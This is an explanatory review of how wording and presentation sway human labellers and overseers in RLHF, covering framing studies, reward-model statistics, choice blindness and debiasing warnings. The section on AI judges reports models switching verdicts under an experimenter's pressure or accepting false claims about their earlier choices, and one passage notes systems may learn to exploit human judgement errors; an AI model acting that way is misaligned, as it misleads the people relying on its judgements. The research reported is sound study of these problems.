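# Reducing framing effects in human feedback and oversight of AI systems

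## What framing effects are and where they enter human feedback

A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by how something is described or presented when its content stays the same. Psychologists and economists have studied these effects since the early 1980s, mostly in decisions about health, money and consumer goods. They matter for AI because developers train many AI systems on human judgements and rely on people to supervise the systems' decisions. Wording that sways these people also affects the training data and the decisions they supervise.

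Debiasing is any measure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgement. Two measures that require little effort are warnings and metainformation. A warning is a message that a specific influence or error may mislead the person judging. Metainformation is information about the material itself, such as who wrote it, how someone chose its wording or how reliable its source is. People use the word "warning" for different messages. A warning about framing concerns the wording, a warning that an AI can err concerns the system's accuracy, and a general instruction to be careful does not specify a danger. Evidence for one of these messages is not evidence for the others.

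### The disease problem

The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. The first would leave 400 people dead for certain, which is the same outcome as saving 200, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

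Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the sure gain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Similarly, 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer the gamble to the sure loss.

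There is little doubt that the effect exists, but the original gap of 50 percentage points is larger than usual. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 similar studies in which 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. A later project varied the subject matter, the numbers and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

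Attribute framing is closer to what AI evaluators do, because it involves rating a single thing. One of its properties is described in positive or negative terms, as when ground beef is "75% lean" or "25% fat", and people rate it more highly when the description is positive. There is less evidence on the size of this effect. Kühberger knew of one meta-analysis, on food, which found a strong effect on attitudes (0.82 standard deviations) and almost none on intentions (0.05).

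### Equivalence and emphasis

Equivalence framing states the same fact in different ways. For example, "this model answers 80% of questions correctly" means the same as "this model answers 20% of questions wrongly" if every answer is either right or wrong. Emphasis framing stresses different true aspects of the same thing. A developer could introduce a chatbot reply as "a full explanation of every step" or as "a 900-word answer to a yes-or-no question". Both descriptions may be true, but neither implies the other.

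If two equivalent descriptions produce different ratings, the wording alone seems to have influenced at least one of them. Emphasis frames give readers different information, so some difference in their ratings may be reasonable. Much of the variation in how AI outputs are presented is in emphasis, so a clear laboratory result on "80% correct" does not automatically apply there.

### From a labeller's choice to a trained model

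In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a high reward. Somebody has to define the reward, and for a task such as "give a helpful answer" nobody knows how to write it down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts human judgements in its place. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, judging behaviour is much easier than demonstrating it, and the judge need not be able to perform the task well. For a language model, the usual procedure runs as follows:

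1. The model produces two answers, A and B, to the same request.
2. A labeller, usually working for pay, picks the better one. This work is preference labelling.
3. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score and so predicts which answer people would prefer.
4. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

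The link between picks and scores in step 3 is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

P is the probability that the labeller picks A, rA and rB are the reward scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The number b sets how closely the labeller's choices follow the scores. At b = 0, the labeller is equally likely to pick either answer, and at a very large b, the labeller nearly always picks the higher-scoring one. If b = 1 and A scores one point higher than B, the labeller picks A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

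The formula has no term for presentation, although researchers can add one. Suppose A and B are equally good, but a flattering description of A raises its share of picks from 50% to 60%. The best-fitting scores then satisfy b(rA − rB) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, when the true difference in quality is zero. If A and B receive the flattering description equally often (counterbalancing), the effects roughly cancel and leave noise. If the description is correlated with some feature of the answers, the reward model learns to reward that feature. Kaufmann and colleagues list as a known hazard of RLHF that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, and a consistent response to wording is the kind of error it could exploit.

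### Four places where a frame can enter

Every message is framed, because it has to take one form rather than another. *The Psychology of Framing*, a review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), makes this point, and the experiments it describes include a parallel for each stage of a labelling task.

Framing can enter through the wording of a question. People give lower estimates of a film's length when asked how short it was than when asked how long it was. "How safe is this answer?" and "How harmful is this answer?" differ in the same way.

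Framing effects can enter human feedback through the instructions. In one experiment, the prompt before a rating task used different names for the same group of people, including "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants". American participants who read "illegal aliens" rated the group more coldly. Labelling guidelines also have to name the things they ask about.

Framing can enter feedback through the label attached to an output. Tasters preferred wines with higher price tags, although all the wines cost the same. An AI system's answer may similarly be labeled with a model's name or a confidence score.

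Framing effects can enter human feedback through the wording of the output. Readers of a story about a cancer patient's "battle" agreed more with fatalistic statements about cancer than readers of the same story told as a "journey".

These participants were not labellers, and the next section covers the direct evidence on AI training labels. The people who run a labelling project write the questions, instructions and tags, and can rewrite them, but the model under training generates the wording of the output. Step 4 then makes whatever wording labellers favoured more common.

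### When is a framing effect an error?

The traditional view is that any framing effect between equivalent frames is irrational, because it violates description invariance, the principle that redescribing the same options should not change a rational person's choice. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence is not enough to make a framing effect irrational. The frames must also be information equivalent, which means that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

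Speakers do not choose frames at random. They are more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it was full before, and to report a research team's successes rather than its failures if the team is otherwise impressive. A listener who hears "30 successes out of 50" therefore learns something about the team that "20 failures out of 50" does not convey, and ignoring it may be irrational. In a short reference entry, *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie complain that researchers had treated frames as if experimenters had surgically implanted them in subjects' brains.

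Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences are enough to produce the effect. Students rated a basketball player 4.93 out of 10 when he had "made 40%" of his shots and 3.42 when he had "missed 60%". Other students read one of the two descriptions and guessed what share of shots a typical player makes. The average guess was 42% among those who read "made" and 49% among those who read "missed". The experimenters passed each guess to another student, who read a neutral description of the player giving both percentages. These students still rated the player higher when the guess came from someone who had read "made" (5.50) than from someone who had read "missed" (4.46). A second experiment found a weaker framing effect among people who knew basketball well and so had less to infer.

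The older explanation is that "lean" and "made" evoke pleasant associations, and Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat it as the common rival account. The basketball result does not refute it, because association may contribute to framing effects even though inference can produce them. Leakage also does not obviously explain the disease problem, where both programmes are described in the same frame and it is unclear why people would take "saved" as a recommendation for the certain one. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, concede this but offer another defence, that preferences are often incomplete. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 with no exact figure in mind. When a person's values do not rank two options, either choice is permissible, so choosing differently under different frames breaks no rule.

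Labellers probably often have to choose between a more thorough answer and one that is easier to read. When neither is clearly better, no single choice may be a mistake. But if the framing settles every such tie in the same direction, the data record a preference that nobody holds, and the reward model is worse for being trained on it. For training, whether the labels are a good guide to quality matters more than whether the labellers made errors.

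If an evaluator knows that a coin toss picked the frame, the wording carries no information about the object, so information leakage can't justify a shift in their judgment. Any remaining shift is an error unless something else justifies it, such as incomplete preferences. On this account, telling evaluators how the wording was chosen, which is a form of metainformation, should shrink the effect.

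The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect weakened consistently when speaker and listener were competitors instead of collaborators, but only occasionally when the speaker seemed less free to choose the frame. People seem to discount a frame more readily when they distrust the speaker's motive than when they learn that the speaker had little choice. The competitive case may be the closer analogy for AI outputs, since training selects for wording that wins approval.

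Some people who are warned about framing may also see nothing to correct. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should let a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick" influence a treatment decision. Just over half thought this would be in the patient's interest, and reading arguments for or against it made no significant difference.

### Measuring whether a warning works

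A test of a warning needs four groups, so that each of the two frames is shown both with and without the warning. Debiasing is the gap between frames without the warning minus the gap with it. In the example below, the top row gives the meta-analytic figures for the disease problem, and the figures in the bottom row are invented.

| | Chose the certain option, "saved" | Chose the certain option, "die" | Gap |
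|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| Warning | 58% | 47% | 11 points |

The debiasing effect is 22 − 11 = 11 points, so the warning has halved the framing effect. A study with only one frame could not have found this, because a message that merely made everyone more cautious might raise both percentages by ten points and leave the gap at 22. Studies should also report the remaining gap, because the subtraction alone can hide overcorrection. If a warning turned a gap of +22 into −22, the subtraction would give 44, but the framing effect would be just as large in the opposite direction.

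Detecting that a debiasing measure has halved a framing gap is much harder than detecting the gap itself. The statistician Andrew Gelman sets out the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people are split evenly between two frames, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the gap, meaning its typical chance variation, is 2σ/√N. Testing the measure means splitting the same N people into four groups, one for each frame with and without the measure. The estimated change in the gap combines four averages, each from N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. The change is also only half the size of the original gap. The ratio of effect to standard error is therefore a quarter of what it was, and because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, restoring it takes 4² =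 16 times as many people.

An experiment needs about 155 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22-point framing effect at the usual threshold of significance. Detecting that a warning halves the effect takes about 2,500 people, or 16 times as many. The multiple is smaller for warnings that work better. According to calculations by the research-methods blog Data Colada, it is 8 for a warning that removes 70% of the effect and 4 for one that eliminates it. The multiple of 16 is relative to the sample needed to detect the effect in a separate experiment on unwarned people. It would be 9 relative to the sample needed to detect the average effect across warned and unwarned people.

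Small trials mislead researchers about how well a warning works. If a study has enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a framing effect, the same number gives only about a 10% chance of detecting that a warning halves it, and the results that do reach significance overstate the reduction more than threefold on average. Researchers also often find a significant framing effect without the warning and a non-significant one with it, and conclude that the warning worked without testing whether the two effects differ. In the basketball study, the framing effect was 1.51 points in the ordinary groups and 1.04 among students who received only guesses, but 268 people were too few to establish that the effects differed.

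### One frame or both

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one frame, and researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both frames, and researchers compare that person's responses. This removes differences between people and usually needs a smaller sample, although detecting that the framing effect has been halved still takes 16 times as many people as detecting the effect itself.

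The drawback of showing participants both versions is that they may notice the test. Researchers have long assumed that people who notice will make their answers agree, so they separate the two versions with filler questions or a delay. In *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, Aczel, Szollosi and Bago ran three experiments on whether this masking helps. Noticing the test does not fully remove framing effects. When McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions of a disease problem in succession, 71% chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 55% in the "die" version. In a ground beef task, 45% of participants rated "85% lean" and "15% fat" differently, and only 15% of all participants changed an answer after seeing the two descriptions side by side.

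Another intervention is to state both the gain and the loss in a single option. The framing effect disappeared when one experiment described the certain programme as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", though Kühberger notes that either the added wording or the added number could have been responsible.

A labeller normally sees each item once, in one wording, so between-subjects studies, where each person sees only one frame, are a better guide to labelling than studies where each person sees both. If a warning works only when people see both frames, part of its effect may come from comparing them, which a labeller normally can't do.

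## Evidence that presentation changes the labels used to train AI

The design of a labelling task can change both the labels and the models trained on them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled hate speech and offensive language using five versions of the same task. The researchers trained a language model, BERT, on each of the five sets of labels. The share of hateful or offensive labels differed considerably between versions, and so did the models' performance and predictions. However, a task's design includes its structure as well as its wording, so this result does not isolate the effect of framing.

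People sometimes change their preference labels even when the presentation stays the same, which makes it harder to show that wording alone changes them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten paid participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", although with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. If a study rewords an item and counts changed answers, the count will therefore include many that would have changed anyway.

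### Responses without a preference behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In each example, one person gave the same reply different scores on different occasions.

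| Response | What lies behind it | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
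| Measurement artefact | The person misread the task or the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these apart by repeating an item after a delay, rewording it, reversing the order of two answers, and comparing a person's ratings of several items that involve the same value. Different scores for the same item suggest a non-attitude, and scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. None of these tests would reveal that one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because both answer consistently.

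In the PRISM dataset, researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, these counts don't show how common either kind is among labels in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what someone could plausibly have a preference about.

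### The same request in different words

To study the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100. The task differs from preference labelling because the raters, all based in the US, judged users' prompts rather than an AI's replies. The dataset contained seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated, giving 673 comparisons. In 240 of these (36%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

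That figure overstates the inconsistency because the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about pupils. By the appendix's counts, about 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction the researchers expected.

They considered the other three pairs equivalent:

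| Subject of the prompts | Average rating, wording A | Average rating, wording B | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across these pairs, 16.7% of comparisons differed by more than 30 points. But in the app pair, the large changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, as ordinary inconsistency would produce. Only the reactor pair shows a clear gap between wordings, and its prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds like a more ordinary aim. The difference between the prompts may be emphasis framing. Nobody rated an identical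 prompt twice, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the 16.7% is due to wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 participants rated two pairs of equivalent prompts for harm on a scale from 1 to 100. Across the two pairs, the average rating shifted by a mean of 17.7 points between wordings. The shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but smaller and not significant for the other. Yet they report that only about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more.

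These numbers seem inconsistent. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 11.5 for the two shifts, which implies shifts of about 25.8 and 9.6 points. For 15 people to average 25.8, their changes must total about 387 points. If 13 of them moved by at most 14 points each, they contributed at most 182, so the other two must have moved by at least about 205 points combined. On a scale from 1 to 100, two people can move by at most 198. Either the 13% measures something other than what the text suggests, or one of the figures is wrong.

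Even without this problem, the survey could suggest only that rewording can move ratings of a particular prompt, because two pairs and 15 people are too few to usefully estimate how often this happens or by how much. One of the pairs was the app pair, whose average had moved by only 1.1 points among 90 PluriHarms raters. The survey also compared "How much do you like this answer?" with "How much do you prefer this response?", which is closer to a labeller's task, but the paper reports no result for that comparison.

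### Inconsistent raters and verdicts of harm

In the paper's most prominent result, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result does not involve rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, then measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, divided by the variation expected in random groups of that person's ratings. People with below-median inconsistency on this measure gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest.

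The researchers then simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The appendix does not give the number of prompts in the simulation. If it covered all 150 in the dataset, 17 flips would be 11%, and the two counts combined would roughly match the reported 18.6%.

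The verdict of five people clearly depends on which five they are, but one person's ratings may vary widely within a theme because it includes both mild and severe prompts. Someone who distinguishes between them will have more varied ratings, and a lower average, than someone who rates every prompt as very harmful. Filtering out "inconsistent" raters might therefore remove some of the more discerning ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

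### Reframed factual claims

Labellers often have to judge whether an answer is true, and a larger experiment tested how wording affects that judgement. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used a language model to rewrite true and false claims in authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestige styles, creating a dataset called FrameRef. In the consensus style, "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" became "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." The researchers paid 120 participants to judge 20 claims each, without looking anything up, and to rate their confidence and familiarity with the topic. The test used 40 claims, each in its original wording and all five styles.

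Participants accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. Acceptance of false claims varied with the style (p = 0.038), but acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably (p = 0.23). The evidence for an effect on false claims is therefore modest, and the p-value is probably too low because the test treats all judgements as independent, although each person made 20.

Confidence depended much more on familiarity than on style. For false claims in the original wording, average confidence was 1.53 out of 5 on unfamiliar topics and 4.46 on familiar ones. Across the rewritten styles, it ranged only from 4.12 (sensationalist) to 4.59 (emotional) on familiar topics. Familiarity did not make people better at rejecting false claims, so they were more confident in their errors on familiar topics.

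De Lima and colleagues conclude that framing effects appear when people know a topic well, because these people accepted false claims in the emotional and prestige styles significantly more than half the time. But they also accepted 66% of false claims in the original wording, which is also significantly more than half. To show that a style changed people's judgement, the researchers would have to compare it with the original wording instead of with chance. The authoritative and consensus styles also add an apparent endorsement, so readers who believe claims in these styles more may be responding to information about the source as well as to the tone.

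### Position, formatting and the question

The order of answers seems to affect people's judgments less than one might expect. Compar:IA is a French government website where users compare replies from two anonymous models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from the site and found that the model listed as A won 49.9% of the time, though they note that the way the dataset was balanced could also explain this. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's ratings of how similar two answers were stayed stable when they saw the pair again in reverse order, although rating similarity differs from choosing a favourite.

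Formatting has a clearer association with votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models were competing and for other measured features, including length and vocabulary. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with that much more bold text would win about 53% of the time instead of 50%. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Bold text may not have caused the extra wins, because it was not assigned at random and answers with more of it may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. It may also make an answer easier to use, which would give voters a reason to prefer it.

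Asking labellers which answer is worse, rather than which is better, could also change their labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) cites an earlier finding about a choice between two holiday destinations, one of which had both more good features and more bad features. People tended to pick that destination both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel. Labellers are usually asked which answer is better and rarely which is worse, and the paper suggests that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers. It found that nine out of ten reward models responded differently to positively and negatively framed prompts, but it did not train models on labels from both questions, so the proposed cause remains untested.

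### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone reverses a preference they have just expressed. Fifty paid participants each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed one reply, labeled as the one the participant had selected as better, and asked why. For each participant, four of these ten pages showed the reply they had rejected. Participants did not report the switch in 182 of these 200 trials (91%).

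Psychologists call the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched choice blindness. In the first experiment on it, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then, when the faces were switched, had to explain a choice they hadn't made. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they missed 87% of the switches at the time. The rate varies a good deal, however. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants missed 59.5% of altered choices.

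The explanations in Wu's study show that the switches counted as "unnoticed" included several different cases. In 42 of the 200 trials, participants justified the switched reply by referring to its content, as if they had chosen it. In 69, they described the reply they had actually chosen, perhaps because they wrote from memory and barely read the page. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either reply. So only about a fifth of the trials provide clear evidence that participants defended a reply they had rejected.

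Wu counts 40% of participants as aware of the manipulation in some form. Eleven reported at least one switch during the task, and nine others reported none but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Together, the eleven reported only 18 of their 44 switches.

Wu takes this to mean that knowing about a manipulation is separate from resisting it. To catch a switch, a participant has to compare the page with a remembered choice while the page is in view, whereas a question asked later may turn a vague suspicion into an explanation. Some participants may also have noticed the switch and said nothing, perhaps because they blamed themselves or the website. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) used pupil dilation to look for such covert detection and report evidence of it in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*.

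Wu argues that undetected switches would corrupt the training signal, but participants had already made their choice when the switch happened, and an ordinary labelling platform would have stored that choice. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for training labels. The result is more worrying for projects that use written justifications to check labels, because people can write a plausible justification for an answer they did not choose.

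Choice blindness also differs from a framing effect, because Wu changed the content rather than the presentation, and did so after people had judged. Both phenomena suggest that people often form a preference while answering instead of consulting one they already hold, which would let wording influence them. But Wu did not vary the wording, so the study does not measure how large that influence is.

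### AI judges

Developers can use language models as judges in place of people, but these models also have weaknesses. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two replies and explain their choice, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the reply it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. When the conversation included the model's choice but not its explanation, acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that the model had relied on its earlier explanation to spot the mistake.

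Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other reply was much better, the median model switched in 91% of trials. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026. An experimenter's opinion is also a stronger intervention than a change of wording.

Position also affects AI judges more than it seems to affect people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. They chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. The three AI judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) favoured the second answer, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. Counterbalancing the order can cancel this kind of bias, but it would not protect against pressure or a false statement about an earlier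 choice.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

To test how wrong labels affect training, Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on them, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion. Wu measured signal by the reward margin, which is the average score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one on test pairs with their original labels. The margin halved with about 16% of labels reversed for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs a model ranks correctly, changed little. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

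This is because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose 80 out of 100 labellers prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model with b = 1, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(80/20), or 1.39. Reversing a random 20% of the labels moves 16 votes from A to B and 4 from B to A, which leaves A ahead by 68 to 32. The gap shrinks to ln(68/32), or 0.75, but A still scores higher. In general, reversing a share s of the labels multiplies A's lead in votes by 1 − 2s, so the lead disappears only at 50%. In this idealised calculation, the score gap halves by the time 25% of the labels are reversed, at the latest, so Gemma's figure of 33% must partly reflect features of its training that the calculation leaves out.

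Wrong labels change how the model ranks answers, as well as shrinking the gaps between their scores. Developers could correct a proportional shrinkage by rescaling the scores, but rescaling wouldn't restore the rankings. With 10% of labels reversed, the model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, though some of this may be normal variation between training runs. Accuracy fell only slightly, because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

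Other experiments confirm that accuracy is a poor indicator of labeling errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found that reward models performed about the same until 30–40% of labels were wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that the performance of a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, declined gradually as the share of random labels increased.

Wu also tested what happens when developers rely on a damaged reward model. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, the damaged model selected the reply it scored highest, and a second reward model, trained on the original labels, scored that selection. When half of the damaged model's training labels were reversed, the selected reply scored no better than a random one. The damaged model's own scores still kept rising as it chose from more replies, so a developer who looked only at those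 scores would have seen steady improvement. Because a reward model scored the final selections, the test does not show how people would have rated them.

The damage depends heavily on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the closest pairs, where the reward scores differed least, the signal nearly vanished in both models, but it stayed largely intact when the reversed labels were the 30% on the clearest pairs. Wu attributes this to close pairs providing much of what the model learns. In Bradley–Terry training, each pair changes the model in proportion to the probability that the model still gives the rejected answer. That probability is 50% for a tie but only about 5% when the preferred answer already scores three points higher. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a reversed label on a clear pair also changes the model a lot. Perhaps obvious differences between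 answers recur in so many other pairs that the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

Reversing the labels on every close pair is a harsher test than having labellers guess, since guesses would still be right about half the time. Framing would do similar damage only if it consistently pushed labellers towards the worse answer in close comparisons. Wording that favours longer or more confident answers could do this when those answers are slightly worse, but none of these experiments measured how often that happens in real preference data.

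## Warnings about framing given to shoppers and auditors

If wording can push labellers towards the worse of two answers that are close in quality, the easiest remedy is to warn them about it. Few experiments have tested whether such warnings help, and none of those below used preference labelling. The most relevant ones drew people's attention to framing itself.

### Online shoppers

Cheng and Wu (2010), in *Debiasing the framing effect*, tested warnings about framing in online shopping. Participants read positively or negatively worded product information with no warning, a weak warning or a strong one. Cheng and Wu also compared participants with high and low involvement, meaning how much they cared about the judgement and its consequences. Either warning reduced the framing effect among highly involved participants, but only the strong one did so among less involved participants.

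Giving shoppers more information does not seem to have the same benefit. In an earlier experiment on internet buyers, Cheng, Wu and colleagues found significant framing effects no matter how many product attributes they described.

One explanation for the result on involvement is that people who care about a judgement are already thinking about it and need only a mild warning, which others overlook. This would be a problem for labelling projects, since people who label for pay may care little about any single item. But making them care more might not help. *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* reports two studies in which high involvement enlarged the framing effect in emotional choices, such as those about human lives, but had the opposite influence in rational ones.

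The role of involvement is also much harder to establish than the effect of a warning. It requires comparing the warning's effect in more and less involved people, and each of those effects is itself a difference between two framing gaps. Splitting N people across two frames, two warning conditions and two levels of involvement leaves N/8 in each group. The standard error of the comparison is then 8σ/√N, four times that of the original framing gap. If a weak warning halves the framing effect in involved people and does nothing for the rest, detecting that difference takes 64 times as many people as detecting the framing effect. That is about 3,000 people for a framing effect of 0.82 standard deviations, the figure from the meta-analysis on food attitudes. If the warning instead eliminates the effect in involved people, it takes 16 times as many, or about 750 people.

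There seems to be no direct replication of Cheng and Wu. The closest follow-up outside shopping is an audit experiment by Septiari and Goedono (2020), *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids*. They mention a 2014 study in which warnings also reduced framing effects on online shoppers, but Cheng and Wu co-wrote it. *The Online Framing Effect*, a master's thesis by Chang (2012), compared text warnings with picture warnings. Every participant saw a warning, so the thesis cannot show whether warnings reduce the framing effect.

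### Students playing auditors

In Septiari and Goedono's experiment, 65 undergraduates and 13 people on a professional accounting programme at an Indonesian university played the part of auditors and estimated how much money a company would fail to collect from its customers. The company's managers had estimated 600,000 rupiah, and the researchers designed the case so that the evidence pointed to 700,000. Participants then saw a higher estimate from a computerised decision aid and could revise their own. Some read that the aid had been correct 8 times out of 10, and others that it had been incorrect 2 times out of 10.

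The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the aid's estimate:

Reliance = (final adjustment − initial adjustment) / (adjustment recommended by the aid − initial adjustment)

An adjustment here is the amount a participant would add to the managers' figure. Someone who first adds 100,000, sees that the aid would add 150,000 and then settles on 120,000 has moved 20,000 of the 50,000 toward the aid's figure, a reliance of 0.4. Reliance is 0 if the participant ignores the aid and 1 if they adopt its figure.

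Participants in the warning groups read their message just before the final estimate. The weak warning stated that "information described in different ways can affect your judgment" and asked them to avoid this. The strong warning stated that the information about the aid's reliability was worded positively, or negatively for the other group, and might affect their choice. A reader could guess the direction of the bias from the strong warning, but neither message stated its direction or size, or warned about the aid's errors.

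| Average reliance on the aid | No warning | Weak warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct 8 times out of 10" | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| "Incorrect 2 times out of 10" | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Gap (from unrounded averages) | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The gap shrank significantly with a warning (interaction p = 0.029), but Septiari and Goedono go too far in concluding that either warning can eliminate the framing effect. For the two warnings combined, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap is about −0.09 to 0.14, so up to half of the original effect may have remained. The experiment was also too small, with 12 or 13 people in each warned group, to show whether the weak and strong warnings differed.

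The gap closed, almost entirely because people who read the positive description relied on the aid less. The message, headed "Warning!", may have made people generally reluctant to follow a machine rather than debiasing them. General reluctance would also have closed the gap, because reliance in the negative group was already 0.13 and had little room to fall. A better test would start from reliance near the middle of the scale in both groups.

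It is also unclear whether the warned participants made better decisions, because a warning can make judgements more consistent by making them all equally poor. The aid was right 80% of the time, yet after a warning people moved less than a fifth of the way towards its estimate. Septiari and Goedono acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish reliance from over-reliance.

The sample also raises doubt, because the researchers dropped 26 of their 104 participants after checking whether they had understood the task and registered the warning. Removing people because of how they responded to a treatment partly undoes random assignment, and those who remain may be the ones most likely to act on a warning. The researchers found no significant difference between the people they kept and those they dropped.

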